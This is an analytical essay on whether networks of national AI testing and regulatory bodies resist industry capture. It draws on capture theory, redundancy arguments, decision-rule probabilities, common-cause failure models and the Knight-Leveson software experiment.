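# Correlated capture across networks of AI regulators

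## What AI oversight bodies do and what it means to capture them

Correlated capture is the capture of several regulators together through something they all depend on, such as a company's permission to test its products or a small group of experts who advise every regulator. This matters for AI because many governments now run bodies that test or regulate advanced AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries that have set up something like the British institute, often with British help. Some writers think this spread makes oversight hard for industry to capture, and others think the bodies have too much in common for their number to help.

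### The Network

The best-known grouping of these bodies is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), and the members first met in San Francisco that November. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the members dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego. The UK took over as coordinator at the same meeting. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to "long-term priorities and pace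 of AI development".

The Network does not license, approve or ban models. Its founding statement set no specific goals, as CSIS pointed out, and only suggested that members might coordinate research, share information and develop tests together. Since then the members have mostly written advice. In February 2026 they published a list of points they agreed on, and in July, around a meeting in Seoul, they completed their first guidance document, the Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is meant for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models and are not part of the developer or the government. It covers tests in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, or the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it fully without forming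 a view on whether a model should go on sale.

The Network's influence is therefore indirect, through members that copy from one another. CSIS wrote in 2024 that the EU might borrow from the Network's work because it had a tight deadline for writing its rules on advanced models, and that the US therefore had good reason to want a say in that work. NIST, the US standards agency, was open about this motive in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), writing that the early consensus reflected many of its own testing centre's efforts and that the centre would keep advocating for US interests.

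### Who can test a model and who can stop one

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments should do their own testing because developers' safety research follows no common standard of quality, and because tests that touch on national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The institute examines models before public release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities that way. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on developers' goodwill.

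British politicians and researchers have been arguing about that gap for much of 2026. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed statutory access and a "power to stop" among the things the UK lacks. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over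 foreign AI firms*, 2026).

The American counterpart was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on much of its published work. By September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It too works by voluntary agreement. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The evaluations concentrate on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. The official mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also makes the centre the industry's main point of contact in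 government. It instructs the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the same small office tests American companies' models and advocates for those companies abroad.

CAISI cannot block a release, and the White House has said it does not want a licensing system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) announced a voluntary framework for early access to advanced models and stated that nothing in the underlying order authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the framework de facto licensing. The framework's text would help settle who is right, but the administration had not released it by mid-October.

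The US government as a whole can stop a model, though. In June 2026 the commerce secretary used export law to require the developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, does not have this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). They stayed off worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

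The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal footing of the three. It supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access, require a developer to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. Developers don't need the office's approval before putting a model on the European market, though it can act against them afterwards. In 2024, CSIS found that nearly all the developers above the act's threshold for the most demanding rules (10^25 computing operations used in training) were American. The office's powers therefore apply mostly to American companies, whose government has told its own testing centre to resist burdensome foreign rules.

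### What a body needs in order to judge a model

Whether or not it has legal powers, an oversight body can assess a model reliably only if it has access to the model, people who understand it, methods for testing it, and money.

Testers need more access than a public account provides. A released model normally refuses dangerous requests, so a tester who wants to know what malicious users could do with it needs a version that doesn't refuse, preferably before the ordinary version is released. Only the developer can provide that version, unless it has published the model for anyone to download.

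AI oversight bodies employ specialists with rare skills. CAISI's teams include cybersecurity experts, biologists and measurement scientists. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. UK AISI has been better at recruiting technical staff into government, even though it pays less than the private sector.

The same model can look highly capable or harmless depending on how a tester questions it. Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can. According to the Network's guidance, weak elicitation can cause a tester to miss abilities that a model does not show by default. Testers can also overestimate a model, because one that saw the test questions during training may score higher than it would on new ones.

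This work costs money, and budgets are uneven. CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's advice for evaluators with limited resources, which is to work out which decision a test will inform and then start with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The advice is sensible, but it also means that a poorly funded institute will skip some of the deeper tests.

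The large developers have more of all four of these things than any oversight body does. A body that runs short of any of them can most easily turn to the companies it is supposed to check.

### Capture and its routes

The modern theory of capture starts with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry wants things only the state can give, such as a subsidy or a barrier against new competitors, and it can offer votes and money in return. The companies are few and have a lot at stake, while each member of the public loses only a little and so has hardly any reason to organise.

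Stigler saw capture as close to the normal condition of regulation. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars had been finding it too easily. It reserves the word for cases where an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture by this standard has to give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry intended this and worked for it. The stricter standard is useful for AI because testers and developers often agree, and an institute that finds a model safe, as its developer hoped, may simply be right.

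The most familiar route to capture is material reward. An evaluator that earns a bonus whenever a model passes has a reason to pass models, even if nobody offers it a bribe. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, would forbid outside testers who work inside a developer from receiving any payment that depends on their findings. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed it.

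An oversight body that depends on the industry for information can be captured without receiving any reward. Suppose a developer lends an institute a model for a week and describes the safeguards it plans to use. The institute can report accurately on everything it received and still mislead its readers, because the developer chose what to send.

The third route is a shared outlook, which James Kwak, a legal scholar writing in Carpenter and Moss's book, named "cultural capture". He argues that regulators gradually adopt an industry's worldview because they identify with its people, look up to them, or know them socially. A tester who admires a developer's research team might give it the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result but not do the same for an unknown company. Cultural capture is hard to police because that tester would sincerely deny having been captured.

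Funders and governments, as well as companies, can capture an oversight body. A foundation that provides most of an evaluator's funding could steer it towards the risks the foundation cares about most, and a government can pressure its own testers. The clearest recent worry of this kind concerns CAISI in the United States. Two unnamed former officials said in November 2026 that it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its assessments. Critics fear that officials might soften its findings in deference to the industry, in which case the government would be passing on company influence as much as exerting its own. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more standing and perhaps more funding. The anonymous accounts describe a reporting line and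 do not prove that anybody changed a finding.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to map these routes for AI, based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews and advocacy in 13. Ten experts mentioned academic capture, nine information management, seven cultural capture through status, and seven media capture. The experts worried most about no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favours some policy goals too heavily over others.

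The counts record what experts thought companies were doing or trying to do, not how often it worked, and 17 interviews are too few for fine comparisons between channels. The study also covered US policy in general, so its findings apply more to lawmaking than to testing laboratories. Still, two of the subtler routes that Kwak and the theorists describe, information and status, appear in it by name. Wei and colleagues recommend remedies along the same lines: more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stricter ethics and transparency rules, and better access to policymaking for civil society.

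### Capture and honest error

Oversight bodies can also make the same mistake without anyone steering them, even if every official involved is honest and competent. If institutes in ten countries run the same public test on a new model, and the test's questions had leaked into the model's training data, they could all report the same inflated score. If all ten use a style of prompt that happens to suit the model badly, they could all miss a dangerous ability.

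An oversight body that uses a bad test can look captured from outside, but it needs a different remedy. Conflict-of-interest rules and secure public funding protect a body against capture, but they don't fix a bad test. New test questions and a wider range of methods would fix it, though they don't help if a captured institute withholds the result.

Capture and honest error are sometimes hard to distinguish. A company might promote a test because it knows the test is lenient, and institutes might then adopt it in good faith, making an error the company intended. Errors that favour the industry can also last longer, because developers have strong reasons to find and report flaws that make their models look more dangerous than they are, and much less reason to look for flaws that make them look safer. A run of mistakes that all favour the industry is therefore grounds for suspicion, though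 by Carpenter and Moss's standard it would not prove capture without evidence of intent.

People disagree about whether a network of oversight bodies protects against capture because they disagree about how independent the bodies are. One view is that a network spreads the risk across independent bodies. A company that wins over the institute in London still has to deal with the bodies in Brussels, Tokyo and Washington, and any one of them may expose what the others let through. The opposing view is that the bodies get their access, experts and tests from the same few sources, so they share the same weaknesses, and whoever controls a source can influence all of them at once.

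## The argument that dispersed oversight is harder to capture

The simplest argument for dispersed oversight is that influencing many regulators takes more work than influencing one. A company that wants a favourable decision from a single national regulator has to win over one set of officials and learn one set of procedures. If ten bodies in ten countries judge the same model, the company has to do this ten times, under different laws, and an argument that pleases officials in one country may annoy those in another. If even one regulator holds out and publishes its findings, winning over the other nine achieves very little.

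Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related argument against a single American AI regulator. Ball, a policy researcher, expects such a regulator to defer to AI companies because they know so much more than it does. But Ball worries at least as much about lobbying by teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks, media companies and others whose income advanced AI threatens. A central regulator would give all of them one place to push for rules that slow AI down or make it less useful. Ball would prefer several competing private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee. Developers who chose to join the scheme would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

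### Why duplication can be useful

The classic defence of overlap in government is Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Landau tells of an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Administrators of the time usually wanted no two government offices to do the same job. Landau disagreed, citing the mathematician John von Neumann's result that a system can be far more reliable than any of its parts if it has enough spare ones. According to the extracts in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau thought the cost would often be manageable because reliability grows much faster than the number of parts.

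Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor on car brakes. If each brake circuit fails one time in ten and the circuits work independently, two fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000. Some legal scholars apply the same reasoning to public programmes. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, gives their example of food stamps and a tax credit for low earners. Both relieve poverty, and one can work even if the other fails.

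Duplication also helps people notice errors. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau wrote that nobody could detect a mistake in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". The same blog gives the example of the US Defense Department, which was paying more than $400 million for an average rocket launch and had little way of knowing that this was too much until SpaceX showed that a launch could cost less than $100 million. A government with one AI institute is in a similar position when the institute reports that a model is harmless. If a second institute disagrees, the government has a reason to check again.

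Economists call a formal version of this idea yardstick competition. *Separation of regulatory powers and development* (2005) gives it as one reason to duplicate regulatory agencies. Two agencies that examine the same thing should usually report similar findings, so a government that compares their reports may notice if one agency has shaded its own, and doesn't have to pay either of them extra for the truth.

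Critics of duplication say it causes waste and confusion. More than a dozen US federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, and Doran argues that Congress seldom creates such overlaps on purpose. In Doran's account, they arise because congressional committees guard their territory, and the overlaps let legislators hand out more favours to interest groups. Governments also set up their AI institutes one at a time, so any overlaps would match what a safety engineer would have designed only by coincidence.

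### Many centres of authority

The political economist Elinor Ostrom defended dispersal on broader grounds. She studied polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority make their own decisions while taking account of one another. In the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small American police forces into big ones, Ostrom and colleagues compared forces that served similar neighbourhoods. They found that the large departments generally did no better than the small ones, and often did worse. The small forces could still share expensive services such as crime laboratories.

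Ostrom's explanation was partly that many small units can try different methods and copy the ones that work, while a mistake by one unit does limited damage. Local elites can take over a small unit, but then people can appeal to a larger one. The chance to learn from different methods is a reason to welcome the variety among the EU's legal powers, Britain's voluntary testing and the American focus on national security. But the police evidence only partly applies to AI. Residents can tell from daily life whether their police are any good, whereas very few people can tell that an AI institute has missed a dangerous ability, so a bad institute could go uncorrected for a long time.

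### Splitting what regulators know

A corrupt regulator can be bribed to conceal only the information it has. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) presents an economic model of this idea, in which dividing the work of regulation reduces the threat of capture.

A company knows more about itself than the government does, so the government appoints a regulator to find out more. But the regulator may care more about its own gain than about the public, and can offer to hide what it learns in exchange for money, a future job or some other favour. To prevent this, the government has to make honest reporting worth at least as much to the regulator as the company's best offer. Economists call this requirement a collusion-proofness constraint. It is expensive to meet when one regulator knows everything, because the company will offer a lot for that regulator's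 silence.

Suppose instead that two regulators share the job. Regulator A tests a model for hacking ability and has found a serious problem, while regulator B tests whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon. If B has found nothing, A's silence is worth 100 to the developer because it would let the launch go ahead. If B has also found a problem, the launch will slip anyway, so A's silence is worth only 20. The developer knows what B found, but A does not. To be sure that the developer will accept, A can ask for a bribe of no more than 20, so a reward slightly above 20 is enough to keep A honest. A single regulator that had run both tests would know when to ask for 100.

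The example depends on A wanting a deal that the developer is certain to accept. Laffont and Martimort state their result for this case, in which regulators make corrupt offers that the company accepts whatever its circumstances. A reward of 20 would not deter A if it were willing to ask for 100 and, whenever the developer refused, to report honestly and collect the reward. When offers are certain to be accepted, the result holds under different assumptions about the company's preferences and about timing.

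AI institutes fit the model loosely. Governments don't pay them a bonus for bad news, so the reward would have to come through reputation, careers or budgets. They also share information, which is one of the Network's purposes. A would then learn when its silence was valuable, but B would also learn what A had found, so the developer would have to silence both.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, consider a protection that relies more on publicity. Their regulator may side with the industry, but it must hold a hearing where advocacy groups can challenge its proposed rule. How much this helps depends partly on how effective those groups are. A foreign AI institute that has tested the same model can play a similar role. It has no authority over the captured institute, but it can publish a result that the captured institute would have to explain.

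### How the decision rule changes the odds

Whether ten bodies are safer than one depends on the decision rule that combines their verdicts. Suppose a developer wants to release a dangerous model, and industry has a 20% chance of capturing any given body. The 20% is illustrative, since nobody has measured how often industry captures AI institutes. Captured bodies always approve the model, while honest ones always spot the danger and object. The example also makes the large assumption that capturing one body doesn't make capturing another more likely. A single agency would then approve the model 20% of the time.

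If one objection stops the release, the developer must capture all ten bodies, and the chance of that is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 million. If a majority of six decides, the developer must capture at least six, and the chance of that is about 0.6%. If one approval is enough everywhere, the release fails only when all ten bodies stay honest. The chance of that is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the dangerous model gets through about 89% of the time.

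| Decision rule | Captures the developer needs | Chance that the dangerous model gets through | Chance of capture per body at which ten bodies do no better than one agency at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection stops release | All ten | About 1 in 10 million | 85% |
| A majority of six decides | At least six | About 0.6% | 42% |
| One approval is enough | Any one | About 89% | 2.2% |

The last column shows how weak each body can be under each rule. Ten very weak bodies can match one fairly good agency if any one of them can stop a release, but if any one can allow a release, each has to be almost impossible to capture. Acquisition Talk makes the same point about a production line on which every step has to work. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the line succeeds only about 37% of the time.

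Giving every body a veto makes it easier to block safe models. A group that wants to keep a safe model off the market needs to capture just one body. If it too has a 20% chance with each of ten bodies, it will succeed about 89% of the time. Ball worries about giving lobbyists one chokepoint, and this arrangement would give them ten. Honest mistakes add up in the same way. Ten bodies that each wrongly object to 5% of safe models would together block about 40% of them.

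### Which rule describes AI today

As of December 2026, none of these rules applies to AI releases, because in most countries a developer can release a model without anyone's approval. Most institutes can only advise and publish. One honest institute may be enough to expose a problem, as under the one-objection rule, but someone else then has to act on it.

Whether developers and governments act on warnings matters more than the number of institutes. If ten institutes are almost certain to produce at least one public warning about a dangerous model, but developers and governments act on such warnings only half the time, the model gets through about half the time. One agency with a veto and a 20% chance of capture would do much better. Adding institutes helps only if several warnings are harder to ignore than one, which is plausible. The institutes must also be willing to publish, which CAISI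 had stopped doing by November.

For harms that cross borders, dispersed oversight works more like a system in which one regulator's approval is enough. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack European computers. If the developer has published the model for download, a later order cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

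The US government has come closest to a worldwide veto. After its export order in June, customers lost Anthropic's two models even in countries whose regulators had not objected. The order shows that one government's objection can stop a release everywhere, at least when the developer is based in that country. But other governments do not have the same power over American developers, so for now this safeguard works like a single agency. If industry captured the officials who use it, nine honest institutes abroad could publish warnings but not issue the order.

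### Bodies that leave the work to each other

Ten bodies might do less work than the calculation assumes, even if none of them is captured. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on guards at nuclear sites. Unlike spare parts in a machine, guards and agencies know about one another, so each may relax, expecting the others to do the work. Sagan called this social shirking. A small AI institute with little money could easily decide not to repeat a test that it believes the British institute is running, and then nobody runs the test if the British institute drops it.

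Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* points out that psychologists have found something similar among bystanders. People who are unsure whether something is wrong look at how others react, and if everybody does this, everybody stays calm. An institute with a borderline result might take the silence of nine other institutes as reassurance, although they could be waiting for it to speak.

The damage from shirking depends on how quickly effort falls as guards are added. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. A second guard raises the force's overall effectiveness to 84%, but further guards lower it, and it reaches zero with six. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force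 then peaks at about 92% and never collapses. With a 5% reduction, it soon becomes almost 100% effective. Bunn finds these slower declines more plausible because many sites around the world employ large numbers of guards.

Bunn also argues that people can be braver in a group. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. They would be more likely to stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to win. Likewise, a small institute might be more willing to criticise a giant developer if other institutes were ready to support it. No public data existed on the strength of any of these effects, and Bunn suggested measuring them in mock attacks. Governments could run a similar test for AI by giving several institutes a model with a hidden fault and seeing how many find it.

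Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, presents a mathematical model in which a political leader assigns a task to one or more agencies, which have their own policy goals and choose how hard to work. Extra agencies can help the leader when the agencies' goals differ from the leader's. They help less when at least one agency already wants roughly what the leader wants, and shirking can then make several agencies perform worse than one. So duplication is most useful to a government that distrusts all its regulators. A government with one regulator it has good reason to trust might do better to give that regulator more money.

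Backups can also encourage other people to take risks. Sagan argues that this happened before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets first supported postponing the launch because of the cold, then changed their minds after an official reminded them that a second seal stood behind the first, but the cold had weakened both seals. A government might similarly put off an AI law because so many institutes are already testing models. In Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of Sagan's ideas, overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to other failures. Shirking wasted effort and made other failures worse. The simulation took most of its assumptions from Sagan, so it shows how his ideas fit together but is weak evidence that they are true.

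### Developers that choose the most lenient body

If developers can choose who checks them, they have a reason to pick the most lenient body, and other bodies may then relax their standards to avoid losing business or influence. Ball's proposal faces this danger because its private regulators would compete on cost as well as methods. Ball says the scheme would include safeguards against a race to the bottom. The most important is probably government oversight, since a government that authorises a private regulator could also withdraw the authorisation. In Ting's model, however, the power to end an agency's role can make extra agencies unnecessary, so a government that used the threat of withdrawing authorisation well would have less need for competition between regulators.

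Developers find it harder to choose a lenient public regulator when regulators' powers depend on where a product is sold. A developer that wants European customers has to deal with the European Commission, however friendly another country's institute may be. Voluntary testing offers weaker protection because a developer can take its model to a lenient institute and advertise the result. That institute's approval will lose its value if customers learn how easy it is to get, which is more likely if a stricter institute tests the same model and publishes the results.

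### Small bodies that cost less to capture

Dispersal may also replace one strong agency with several weak ones. A small institute may depend on a few people whom a developer could hire away or win over. Expanding quickly can make this worse. Bunn notes that nuclear sites forced to recruit guards in a hurry risked skimping on background checks and training.

The decision rule again determines how much this matters. Suppose a company needs 10 units of effort to capture a single agency, and the government splits that agency into ten small bodies that each take 1 unit to capture. If one objection stops a release, the company has to capture all ten bodies, which still takes 10 units. If a majority decides, it needs 6 units, and if one approval is enough, it needs 1. In this example, splitting a fixed budget never makes capture harder and usually makes it easier.

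Defenders of dispersal can reply that each new national body adds to the total resources a company would have to overcome, since governments fund their institutes separately and Japan's does not take its money from Britain's. Bunn similarly argues that one traitor in a guard force of five could be disastrous against three attackers, but one in a force of 20 probably would not matter much. The comparison holds for AI if the remaining honest bodies can stop a release or get others to act on their warnings. If a company needs only one approval, it can ignore the well-funded institutes and concentrate on the weakest.

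## Why separate checks can fail together

The chance of 1 in 10 million that industry captures all ten bodies holds only if capturing one makes it no easier to capture the next. Engineers face the same problem when they multiply the failure rates of a machine's parts. They assume that the parts fail for unrelated reasons, but the parts may share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a designer's mistake. One fault can then disable all of them, which engineers call common-mode or common-cause failure.

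A single cause can make separate safeguards fail together, as when cold weakened both of Challenger's seals. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration disturbed all three parts of a triply redundant system. A fourth part of the same design would probably have been disturbed too. Engineers look for these common-cause failures but haven't eliminated them. According to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, risk assessments for American nuclear plants still treat them as important contributors to risk.

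### How a small shared risk changes the odds

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify the problem. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that the model assumes every component in a group fails whenever the common cause occurs. If p is the probability that a given check fails, the beta factor, β, is the share of p that comes from causes that affect all the checks at once.

All n checks can then fail in two ways. The common cause may occur, with probability βp. Or each check may fail for reasons of its own, with probability (1 − β)p for each, and all n may happen to do so together. Adding the two gives:

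P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The result is approximate because it counts twice the rare cases in which both things happen.

If each of the ten bodies again has a 20% chance of capture, and a tenth of that chance comes from something they all share, the first term is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The second term is 0.18 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 28 million, which is too small to matter. The chance that industry captures all ten rises from about 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 50, even though 90% of each body's risk is still independent of the others.

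Two bodies fail together 5.2% of the time, three 2.6% and five 2.02%. After that the figure stays at about 2% however many governments join. Halving the shared part of the risk, or making every body half as easy to capture, would lower it to about 1%. After the first four or five bodies, a government would therefore do better to reduce the shared risk or make each body harder to capture than to help another country set one up.

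The 10%, like the 20%, is illustrative. Nuclear engineers can estimate such figures from decades of records of failed pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable record for AI institutes. The model is also crude, because a common cause in it affects either every check or none. Four of the ten bodies might rely on the same contractor while the other six do not. Ma and colleagues write that nuclear assessments mostly use two more detailed models, the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which can give separate probabilities for two, three or more components failing together.

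### How many independent checks ten bodies are worth

Oversight bodies also produce scores, and a government may want to average them. Suppose ten institutes each estimate how often a model gives dangerous help. The average is usually more accurate than a single estimate because one institute's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. If all ten tend to overestimate together, the errors cancel less.

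The symbol ρ (rho) stands for the correlation between two institutes' errors. It is 0 if the errors have no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 if they always do so in exact proportion. If every institute's error has the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation, the average of n estimates has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of checks:

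m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten institutes and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8, so the ten estimate the true value about as well as two independent institutes would. A hundred would still count as slightly fewer than two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The formula measures the precision of an average. It doesn't give the chance that every body misses the same danger, and using it to estimate that chance can be badly misleading. In the beta-factor example, the correlation between any two bodies' failures is only about 0.08, so the ten bodies count as 5.7 independent ones. That many independent bodies would all fail together about once in 10,000 cases, but the ten bodies in the example all fail together once in 50.

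Now suppose the ten bodies form five pairs. The two members of a pair always fail together, but each pair fails independently of the others. The average correlation is higher than before, about 0.11, yet all ten bodies fail together only about once in 3,000 cases. The average correlation matters less here than whether a single cause can affect all ten bodies.

The formula also leaves out any error that never varies. If ten institutes use a test that always understates the danger by the same amount, their remaining errors may be completely unrelated. Their average would then be very precise but would still understate the danger by that amount.

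### Twenty-seven programs and their shared mistakes

The best-known test of independence comes from software. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal of N-version programming to 1978. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Different programmers should make different mistakes, so if one of three versions is wrong, the other two should outvote it. The method costs roughly N times as much as a single program, which largely confined it to safety-critical systems. People have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

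In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment on whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task with each other. To qualify, a program had to pass 200 random test cases, and each program got a different set so that the test wouldn't filter the same faults out of all of them. Twenty-seven programs qualified, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

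The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times if the failures had been independent, but this happened 1,255 times. In more than half of those cases at least three programs failed, and in two cases eight did. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

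Local teaching doesn't explain the overlap, since one of the Irvine programs failed on all 323 cases that one Virginia program failed on. Many of the shared faults came from gaps in understanding. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other people's.

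Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result, which came from one problem, mostly inexperienced programmers, and programs of about 1,000 lines at most. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But later experiments had similar results, according to *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001).

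Some engineers had hoped to test software cheaply by running two versions and accepting the output whenever they agreed. Knight and Leveson objected in their 1986 paper that this hides any error the versions share, and noted that two earlier experiments had also assumed that matching outputs were correct. Comparing AI institutes' reports, the idea behind yardstick competition, has the same weakness. It can expose an institute that is alone in shading its findings, but two institutes with the same misleading information will agree with each other.

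They also wrote that versions have no chance of avoiding common design faults unless the specifications are independent too. In one earlier project, the teams had three specifications in three different languages, but the same person had written all of them. If ten institutes followed the Network's guidance on automated testing exactly, all ten teams would be working from the same specification.

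No one could confirm from experience that a network is as safe as independence implies. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers need to see about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. By the same rule, a claim of 1 in 10 million would need about 46 million, and there will not be that many dangerous models for institutes to test. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify accepting it without experimental evidence.

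### Why teams that never meet fail on the same cases

The students hadn't copied from one another, so something else must have made their programs fail together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already offered a theory of how this happens, starting from the observation that some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine asking a great many teams to write the same program. For any input x, some proportion of their programs will fail, and this proportion, θ(x), is the input's difficulty. Two teams that work separately will both fail on x with probability θ(x) squared, exactly as independence requires. But nobody knows in advance which input will come up, so the overall chance is the average of θ squared over all inputs:

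P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence gives only the first term. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so real programs will almost always fail together more often than independence predicts. This can happen even if the teams never communicate. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

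Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up program that faces only five possible inputs, one of them much more common than the rest. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time. If two versions failed independently, both would fail about 0.003% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. If the first version fails, the second has a 64% chance of failing too.

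The same reasoning applies to institutes and dangerous models. Suppose that 80% of dangerous models are easy to recognise and each institute misses only 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each institute misses 80% of those. Each institute still misses 20% overall. Even if ten institutes never speak to one another and no company tries to influence them, all ten will miss about 2.1% of dangerous models through honest error alone, which is about the same as in the beta-factor example.

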